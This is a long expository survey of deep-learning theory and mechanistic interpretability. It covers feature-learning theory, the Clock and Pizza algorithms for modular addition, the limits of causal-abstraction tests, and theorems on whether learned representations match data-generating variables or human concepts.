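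*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between the two sides of the neural feature ansatz for four tasks on photographs of faces. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) says the correlation is usually high but not perfect, and varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved the ansatz for deep linear networks under certain conditions, with the exponent α equal to one divided by the number of layers. They also found nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but violate the ansatz, so it is a useful approximation rather than a general law. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative, derived from first principles, for layers trained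 with a penalty on large weights.

Even a perfect match would leave much of the function undescribed, because the ansatz identifies which input directions matter but not what the network does with them. For two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the product and half the sum of squares are different functions with the same G. The ansatz also requires the trained network's sensitivities, so it relates two properties of a trained network and can't predict either from the data alone.

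### The dispute over learning mechanics

An April 2026 review on the Alignment Forum, *Quick Paper Review*, accepts that there will probably be some theory of this kind but doubts that it will be broad or useful enough to be called a "theory of deep learning". The reviewer objects that such a theory offers no hope of finding the algorithm inside any particular network, and so can't be used to audit one rigorously. The reviewer also argues that most of the work explains results that were already known. The reviewer considers µP the main exception, but thinks engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a toy model.

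Simon and colleagues largely accept the first point. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the testing of behaviour to psychology. In the Imbue interview, Simon said that quantum physics alone can hardly explain thought, but that nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. On this view, a theory of training should support the search for mechanisms without replacing it. For example, many interpretability researchers assume that a network's features correspond to directions among its activations, and a theory of training could establish when they do. This division of labour is sensible but so far mostly a plan, and Simon and colleagues themselves list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem.

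The reviewer softened the second objection within days. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the work on rich infinite-width networks, including µP, with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer had thought µP was one brilliant researcher's achievement and had missed the earlier work behind it. But the reviewer still considers a theory of why networks generalise, or of which features they learn, far from established, and adds in a comment that µP by itself has little to do with safety.

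The same critic argues in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the aims of learning mechanics have become too modest to be interesting. A commenter defends theory by comparing it to physics before the standard model of particles, when physicists' tools could explain only a small part of what they observed. The critic replies that physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep-learning theory has statistical relationships, such as scaling laws, but only rudimentary ideas about the mechanism that makes trained networks capable. The reply seems fair about the present, but it doesn't show that the tools will fail to develop. The commenter also reports that the theory of rich networks reproduces the algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition, or clock arithmetic, while the neural tangent kernel does not. If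 so, the claim that such theories can never reveal an algorithm is too strong, at least for simple tasks.

Others think the main gap is a theory of data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that learning theory is already quite sophisticated, so its weak connection to the best language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but no theory can derive this from the three tasks' loss functions. The reviewer replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asks why an adequate explanation must exist. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of both data and learning are necessary.

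Chizat and colleagues trained classifiers on the same images in both regimes, but test accuracy differed by about 30 percentage points between them, which a theory of data alone could not have predicted. However, the components of a deep linear network come directly from correlations in the data, and Cagnetta and colleagues predicted how fast the loss falls from only two statistics of the text. Those statistics are enough to predict an average over all tokens. Predicting which procedure a network will learn for a particular task would require much more detailed knowledge of the data, and theorists have so far made such predictions only for simple, artificial tasks.

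## Algorithms found inside small networks, and rival accounts of the same network

Modular addition is one of those simple, artificial tasks. The sum of two numbers below 113, modulo 113, is their ordinary sum, minus 113 if that sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The ideal function can therefore be described in one line before training starts, but nobody knew in advance how a trained network would compute it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for one small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and later researchers have used the task so often that it has become a standard testbed.

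### Adding angles

The network has one attention layer with four heads, followed by a middle layer of 512 units. It has about 227,000 weights. It receives each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 30 is closer to 31 than to 90. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

By the end of training, the network places every number on five circles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine.

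On the circle with k = 14, each number is about 44.6° further round than the one before. This puts 100 at 140.2° and 30 at 258.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is exactly where 17 sits. The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it adds the angles A and B using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

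For 100 and 30, the first gives (−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978), or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), added up over the five circles. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113. The table shows the scores for a = 100 and b = 30, rounded to two decimals and with all five circles counted equally. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others.)

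| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One circle would not be enough, because 25 sits right beside 17 on the first circle and scores 0.998 there, so a little noise could put 25 ahead. The other circles put 25 in different places, so its total is far lower than 17's. No wrong answer has a higher total than the answer 33.

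### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues took the weights that turn each number into its internal representation and split them into frequencies, as one might split a sound into pure tones. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the middle layer to the 113 possible answers with an error of less than 0.55%.

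The activations also matched the algorithm's intermediate steps. Each of the ten patterns defines a direction in the middle layer's activations, and along each direction, a multiple of the predicted cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with this formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the formula leaves out was apparently making the network slightly worse.

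They also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they blocked only the ten directions in the middle layer's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

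This is strong evidence because the five frequencies are enough for the network to work, and it fails without them. The explanation was incomplete, however. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 middle units well, but not the other 79. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the middle layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

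### The delayed jump in test accuracy

Before learning this algorithm, the network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked what had happened in between by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. But the network came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, so the algorithm was forming long before it showed in the test results. The sudden improvement came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

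Weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, pushed the networks to switch from memorised answers to the algorithm, which works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the jump never happened. The two measures require knowing the final algorithm, so they could not have been used to predict the jump, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to forecast when such a jump will come.

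In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) replicated the result for 113 numbers, though two of the three had worked on the original study.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and named the algorithm from the earlier study the Clock. The Clock's difficult step is multiplying two cosines, which an attention layer can do but a layer that only adds and sets negative results to zero cannot easily do. So they trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention was fixed at a constant value.

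Both networks place the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 9 and 4 all add up to 1 o'clock. If a straight line joins the numbers in each pair, the midpoints of these lines all lie on a single line through the centre. The midpoints for pairs with a different total lie on a different line through the centre. These lines through the centre cut the face into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values to read off the answer. It can compute them easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

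The two algorithms give the candidate c different scores:

Clock: cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

where p is 59 here. The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It vanishes for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. A Pizza network should therefore have trouble with nearly opposite pairs.

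Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by restricting the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With its main circle alone, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on the difference.

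They then varied the strength of attention gradually across many networks and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. The switch came later in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may use both algorithms, each on different circles.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. But by a strict test, Zhong and colleagues found circular representations in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these to future work, so the well-understood networks are a minority even for this task.

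### Opening the middle layer

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the layer that earlier studies had left unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had checked what the Pizza network's middle layer does by running it on every possible input, which confirms the result but gives a description no shorter than the table of outputs.

The midpoint of two numbers points in the direction of half their summed angle (or directly away from it), so the middle layer has to double that angle. Let s be the half-angle and C the angle of a candidate answer. Each unit responds to s with its own shift φ, and Yip and colleagues found that its effect on the scores has almost exactly twice that shift. A unit's contribution is then roughly max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ). If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread shifts, adding them up would give an integral:

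∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest when C equals 2s, the full summed angle. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per unit. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the result was within 3% to 5% of the exact integral. The interpretation also let them prove a looser limit on the error without running every input. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each unit's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides, as the account requires.

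This explanation replaces hundreds of separate units with one formula. But when Yip and colleagues compared the network's final scores with the two formulas, the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network was supposed to use the Pizza method. They traced this to a weaker second frequency in each unit, usually double the main one, which adds to the correct answer's score where the Pizza method is weak. The part of the middle layer that takes absolute values still followed the Pizza formula closely (R² of 0.99), so someone who looked only at the outputs would have identified the wrong mechanism.

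Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there are two algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and plotted all units of the same frequency together rather than singly. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the first layer's values formed a flat disc, as one would expect from adding the two positions. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable on their measures. They prove that the Clock's pattern can't arise in this layer if units have the simple form they usually observe, and conclude that it does not occur naturally. Some of the same researchers had already argued for a single shared method in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*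 (2025).

Their evidence makes it hard to argue that the two networks have nothing in common, but the networks still differ in ways that Zhong and colleagues measured. Small changes to the two inputs have nearly identical effects on the Pizza network's scores (99% similarity) but quite different effects on the Clock network's (33%). Three years of work on networks that add two small numbers has not settled whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one. The answer depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, which is the difficulty Seiller raised with Euclid's method.

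### Is training a search for programs?

Some researchers see the modular-addition network as an example of what deep learning does in general. Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) sets out this view in detail, and he says it is already common among interpretability researchers and at leading AI companies. He starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but Furman hypothesises that deep learning works because it does something similar in a practical way, searching for simple programs built from reusable parts.

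His main evidence, apart from modular addition, comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers who traced its connections found a unit that responds to dogs' heads and receives strong input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector similarly receives input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The same edge detectors contribute to detecting many different objects, much as one subroutine can be used in many parts of a program.

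Furman acknowledges that these cases don't show that networks always learn this way, or that training consistently favours simplicity. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because people publish the algorithms they manage to find. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, found surprisingly few studies of which algorithms language models use. And in the modular-addition network, a penalty on large weights pushed training towards the better solution. That solution had smaller weights and was also the more compact method, but the two need not coincide.

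A commenter with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that the hypothesis only renames curve fitting, because every program computes a function and finding one that fits the data is therefore a kind of curve fitting. Furman agreed that this is trivially true but replied that the hypothesis makes the converse claim, that fitting a very general function by gradient descent behaves like a search for simple programs. Furman found this surprising because nobody asked for it and nobody knows how to carry out such a search efficiently. Fitting a polynomial does not have this property.

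The commenter then wondered why anyone would doubt the claim, and expected networks to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest. The commenter compared these solutions to living things and evolved programs, which are modular in many ways but have many odd dependencies between parts.

Furman's reply seems logically sound, since a network that is literally a curve fitter can also carry out an algorithm. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* holds that a network whose only nonlinear step sets negative values to zero can capture a real pattern, even though the function it computes is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Ordinary interpolation would not help with modular addition anyway, because the labels contain no information about which numbers are neighbours. But the reply also makes the hypothesis depend on a test for whether a network contains a particular program.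 Furman asks what would make a reported circuit a discovery and not "just a pattern they liked".

### Swapping internal states

The most developed test uses causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate values and matches each value to part of the network's internal state. The researcher then swaps a value between two runs of the algorithm, and swaps the matching state between two runs of the network on the same inputs. The algorithm describes the network if both swaps change the outputs in the same way.

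Suppose a network is given four items and must answer "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For A, A, B, C, it finds that the first pair matches and the last doesn't, so it answers "no". For D, E, F, F, it finds that the first pair doesn't match. If this result replaces the first pair's result in the A, A, B, C run, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". If the network uses the same algorithm, copying the activations that represent the first pair's result from the D, E, F, F run into the A, A, B, C run should also change its answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

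Such swaps, like changing the running total in the majority-vote example, can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. But the result depends on how one matches activations to intermediate values. Early work matched each value to a set of single units. Later methods first apply a learned rotation to a layer's activations, so that a value can correspond to directions spread over many units. The definition permits any reversible transformation, however complicated.

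Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If the transformation is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task passes as a description of any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. A complicated enough transformation can then do the computation credited to the network. It can extract whatever value the algorithm needs, because each layer still contains everything about the input, and it can direct the swapped run to the right output, because some state leads there.

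The proof shows only that such a transformation exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training. For a small network on the four-item task, a flexible transformation gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, while rotations gave good results in the early layers and much worse ones in the third. Whether the intermediate values seem to disappear after the early layers therefore depends on the kind of transformation used.

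They then tried networks that could not do the task. The flexible transformation reached over 80% on the four-item task in a network with random, untrained weights. For language models, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies which of two orders the names come in and picks the answer accordingly. It matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly on test examples not used to train the transformation. These models had not been trained on any English, so the match is not evidence of how they process names.

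In practice the method did not succeed with every algorithm. One that copies the first of the four items stayed at around 50% under every transformation tried, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the transformations still being too weak. The results with rotations were also more informative than the theorem might suggest, because in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model a rotation came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, after the model had learned the task. So a match can still be good evidence if the allowed transformations are tightly restricted, but it is no evidence if any transformation is allowed.

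### Many circuits in a nine-unit network

Restricting the matches does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check nearly every possible explanation. Their first network has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

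A search of the network found 85 circuits, meaning parts that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 readings that treat its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistently with their activations, for a total of 45,543. Another search started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where they would pass the swapping test. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

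As the networks' middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question why an explanation should be rejected merely because its circuit has one extra unit.

The totals probably overstate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), which puts few constraints on an explanation, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that hardly matters. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes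 handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to XOR.

Méloux and colleagues also require less evidence for a circuit than Nanda and colleagues gave for modular addition. They require the circuit to work without the rest of the network, while Nanda and colleagues also checked that the rest fails without the circuit. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out, a requirement that would presumably eliminate many of the 85.

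The result still undermines a common assumption, shared by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that each network has only one true account of its internal steps for an explanation to match. If several accounts pass every proposed test, a researcher cannot tell which is right.

### Restrictions, baselines and uncertainty

One remedy is to restrict the match between algorithm and network in advance, for instance to rotations. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues then no longer applies, but the restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that some of it is stored differently. A strict limit may therefore miss a real mechanism, while loosening it risks finding one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. They note that researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, small models trained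 to read information out of a network's activations. Proposals then included measuring a probe's accuracy against its complexity and counting the bits needed to describe it, but none ended the debate.

A random baseline is simpler. The researcher applies the same method to a network with random weights and counts only the improvement over that result as evidence. A perfect score on the sentence about Juana and Kristi is not evidence if an untrained model also gets one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many kinds of explanation fail this comparison, including some from sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features in language models. The title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs and found apparent brain activity using the standard statistics of the time. The paper recommends treating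 an explanation as a statistical estimate, comparing it with explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For the XOR network, that would mean reporting that 85 circuits pass the test instead of presenting only the first one found.

Using a random network as a baseline can show that a method finds structure where there is none. It would not decide between the two XOR algorithms that passed, because both were in a trained network that does compute XOR.

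Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up the demand for a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable when the rival accounts agree about everything one intends to do, but they may not agree for the network that Yip and colleagues studied. The Clock formula is the better guide to the intact network's scores, but the Pizza account is more useful to someone who plans to remove the secondary frequencies, because it identifies the sums that would become less certain, which are those whose two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle.

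## Whether a network's internal variables match human concepts

The internal variables of the network that adds modulo 113 were easy to explain because they turned out to be sines and cosines, which people had studied for centuries. Another network's mechanism could be just as compact but use variables that nobody has a word for. Several theorems give conditions under which a network's variables must match those of another network, of the process that generated the data, or of a person's model of the same world. These conditions are strict, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real networks meet them.

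### When predictions determine a representation

Most classifiers and language models turn their last layer into probabilities in the same way. That layer produces a list of M numbers, f(x), called a representation of the input. Each possible answer y has its own list of M weights, g(y), and the network's probability for y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all answers y′).

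Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the predictions of such a network determine its representation up to a linear change. Take two networks that give the same probabilities for every input. For any two answers a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), because the sums cancel, and it must be the same in both networks. M pairs of answers give M linear equations. If the equations are independent in both networks, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, solving them gives

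f₂(x) = A f₁(x),

where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. Each number in one representation is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the other.

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of values in the network's last layer. Language models meet this easily because they have tens of thousands of tokens and usually a few thousand values in that layer. ResNet50, a common image classifier, does not meet it on ImageNet, because its last layer has 2,048 values and there are only 1,000 classes.

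Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that, after the best linear transformation, the last layers were more alike than the earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the theorem also assumes that the networks' predictions are exactly equal, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that they are even close. Suppose a token's true probability is 1 in 100,000 and a network gives it 1 in a million. This adds only about 0.000014 nats to the loss, but it shifts the logarithm in the equations by 2.3.

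### Recovering the variables behind the data

Two networks could agree with each other and both miss the variables that generated the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that this can't happen for one idealised kind of data. Slightly simplified, their assumptions are:

- Every example belongs to one of a finite number of classes. Each class c has a centre v_c on the surface of a unit sphere in d dimensions, and the centres are numerous and well spread out.
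- The hidden variables z of an example are also a point on this sphere. The process picks z with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so points near the centre of the class are the most likely, and κ controls how tightly they cluster.
- A generator turns z into the input x, and never turns two different values of z into the same x.
- The network consists of a continuous function f with d outputs and a final layer of weights, and it reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss for predicting the class.

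Under these assumptions, f(x) is a linear function of z. When the loss is at its minimum, the network's predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log ratio of the probabilities for classes a and b as κ(v_a − v_b)·z. In the network, the same ratio is (w_a − w_b)·f(x), where w_a and w_b are the final weights for the two classes. Equating these for d suitable pairs of classes and solving gives f(x) = Az, where A is a fixed matrix. The network therefore recovers z up to a linear map, even though it was trained only on class labels.

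In simulations with 5 hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear readout recovered the variables almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). R² fell to 0.821 with 20 variables and to 0.655 with tightly clustered classes. The theorem covers both cases, so training on finite data evidently doesn't achieve the recovery it predicts. Changing the distribution of z, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions, barely lowered R² in one case (0.996) but lowered it more in another (0.854).

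Reizinger and colleagues also tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, which people had labelled for properties such as texture and shape. Linear readouts detected most properties better than chance, but some, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, could also be read from the raw pixels or from an untrained network. The researchers accept that these labels are probably not the true variables behind photographs.

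For language, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a passage x and its next token both come from hidden concepts, each with a finite number of possible values. They conclude that the last-layer representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·(ln p(c₁|x), ln p(c₂|x), …) + b,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values. The representation would then reflect how probable each combination is given the text, much like the belief states that Shai and colleagues read out of small transformers. This could explain why the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between "king" and "queen". If each pair differs only in gender, everything else cancels.

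Besides the diversity condition, the result requires that the passage and its next token almost determine the concepts. There must also be M + 1 tokens that each suggest nearly the same concepts when seen alone, and swapping one for another after a given passage must barely change the probability of any combination of concepts. Even then, A may not be reversible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the number of values in a typical representation. Recovering the concepts is realistic only if their probabilities have some simpler structure, for example if the concepts are independent given the passage.

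Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia and LLaMA models, using 27 pairs of inputs from earlier work. The inputs in each pair differed in one concept. A classifier trained to detect a concept pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between the two representations in its pair, and not in the directions for other concepts. This is fairly weak support for the theory, because the classifiers and the differences came from the same pairs and were likely to agree anyway.

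### What a linear change leaves undecided

Suppose the data depend on two hidden variables, an object's size s and its brightness b, and a network has two units that compute s + b and s − b.

| Object | Size | Brightness | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

The network's units still contain all the information about size and brightness. The network can compute a class score of 3s + b as twice the first unit plus the second, which gives 4, 7 and 6 for the three objects, as before. A person who already has the concept of size can train a linear readout on labelled examples and recover size perfectly, as half the sum of the two units. But a person who starts from the units will find "large and bright" and "large and dark", and the theorems give no reason to prefer one pair of variables to the other. The choice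 matters for interventions, because adding 2 to the first unit raises both size and brightness by 1.

Further assumptions can narrow the options. If the final weights for each class must have length 1, the theorem by Reizinger and colleagues leaves only rotations, reflections and a change of scale, but these can still turn s and b into s + b and s − b. Sparse autoencoders rely instead on the assumption that only a few of the true variables are active at once. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats this assumption as a separate hypothesis about how the data arise.

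Natural data probably violate several of the theorems' assumptions. Different scenes can produce the same photograph, because a photograph doesn't show what is behind a wall. A sarcastic sentence can likewise match a sincere one word for word. Real classes also vary by different amounts; dogs differ from one another more than tennis balls do. Orientation is also hard to fit to these assumptions, because a full turn leads back to the start, and Reizinger and colleagues left such variables out of one of their tests.

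Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would recover the variables that generated the data, which need not match human concepts. For example, the pixels in a photograph of a face depend on lighting, skin reflectance and the angles of thousands of small patches of the face. How friendly the face looks may be a complicated function of all of these, and no theorem about linear readouts ensures that a network represents friendliness simply.

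### Variables that two agents can translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with hidden variables of their own choosing, without assuming which variables really generated the data. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two such models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell look for the conditions that still guarantee that Bob's variable determines Alice's.

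They split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe. They also assume mediation, which means that each agent's variable explains all the dependence between the parts. For example, once Bob knows the value of his variable, X₁ gives him no further information about X₂. Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he has chosen, if and only if she could work out the value of hers from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. This property is called redundancy, and a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

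The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. Measuring any sizeable region gives the same temperature, and once that is known, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about a distant one.

Redundancy is sufficient because anything Alice can work out from either part alone is information the parts share, and Bob's variable contains all the information they share. It is necessary because X₁ and X₂ each mediate trivially, so Bob could choose either as his variable. To be a function of whatever Bob picks, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each part.

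The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. A person who sees only the second batch can almost always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that a person who knows the bias can tell which side came up more often in the first batch with an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

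Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, though. One example is a pair of yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to be yes or no, that agree 90% of the time. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each answer alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the answers agree. The first answer is itself a poor approximation to a natural latent, because the second answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1.

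The theorem is encouraging for concepts like temperature, since it applies to any network that makes the same predictions and whose internal variables mediate. It guarantees that a translation exists, but not that the translation is simple or that anyone could find it. A network that just copied X₁ into its activations would meet the mediation condition, but it would contain the temperature only in the sense that the raw data does. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents more directly, because a natural latent is the least information that fully explains how the parts are related. This conjecture is reasonable, but they haven't proved it.

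### Whether models converge

Some evidence suggests that different networks arrive at similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two networks mainly by comparing neighbours. For each input, it finds the 10 other inputs with the most similar representations in each network, then counts how many appear on both lists. To compare a vision model with a language model, it gives the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions.

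Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, two networks shared about 1.6 of the 10 nearest neighbours they each gave a picture. This is far above the 0.1 expected from unrelated networks with 1,024 pictures, but most of the neighbours still differed.

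Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world, certain networks that learn which observations occur together arrive at the same similarities whether they observe pictures or words. The similarity of a and b is then

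ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is high if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The proof requires every observation to be a complete record of the underlying event. Huh and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did produce closer matches between vision and language models, as their account predicts.

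Their study of colour comes closest to human concepts. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in photographs, and separately by their representations in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the similarities people perceive between colours.

The wider claim depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give positive scores even to random data when the representations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs of layers.

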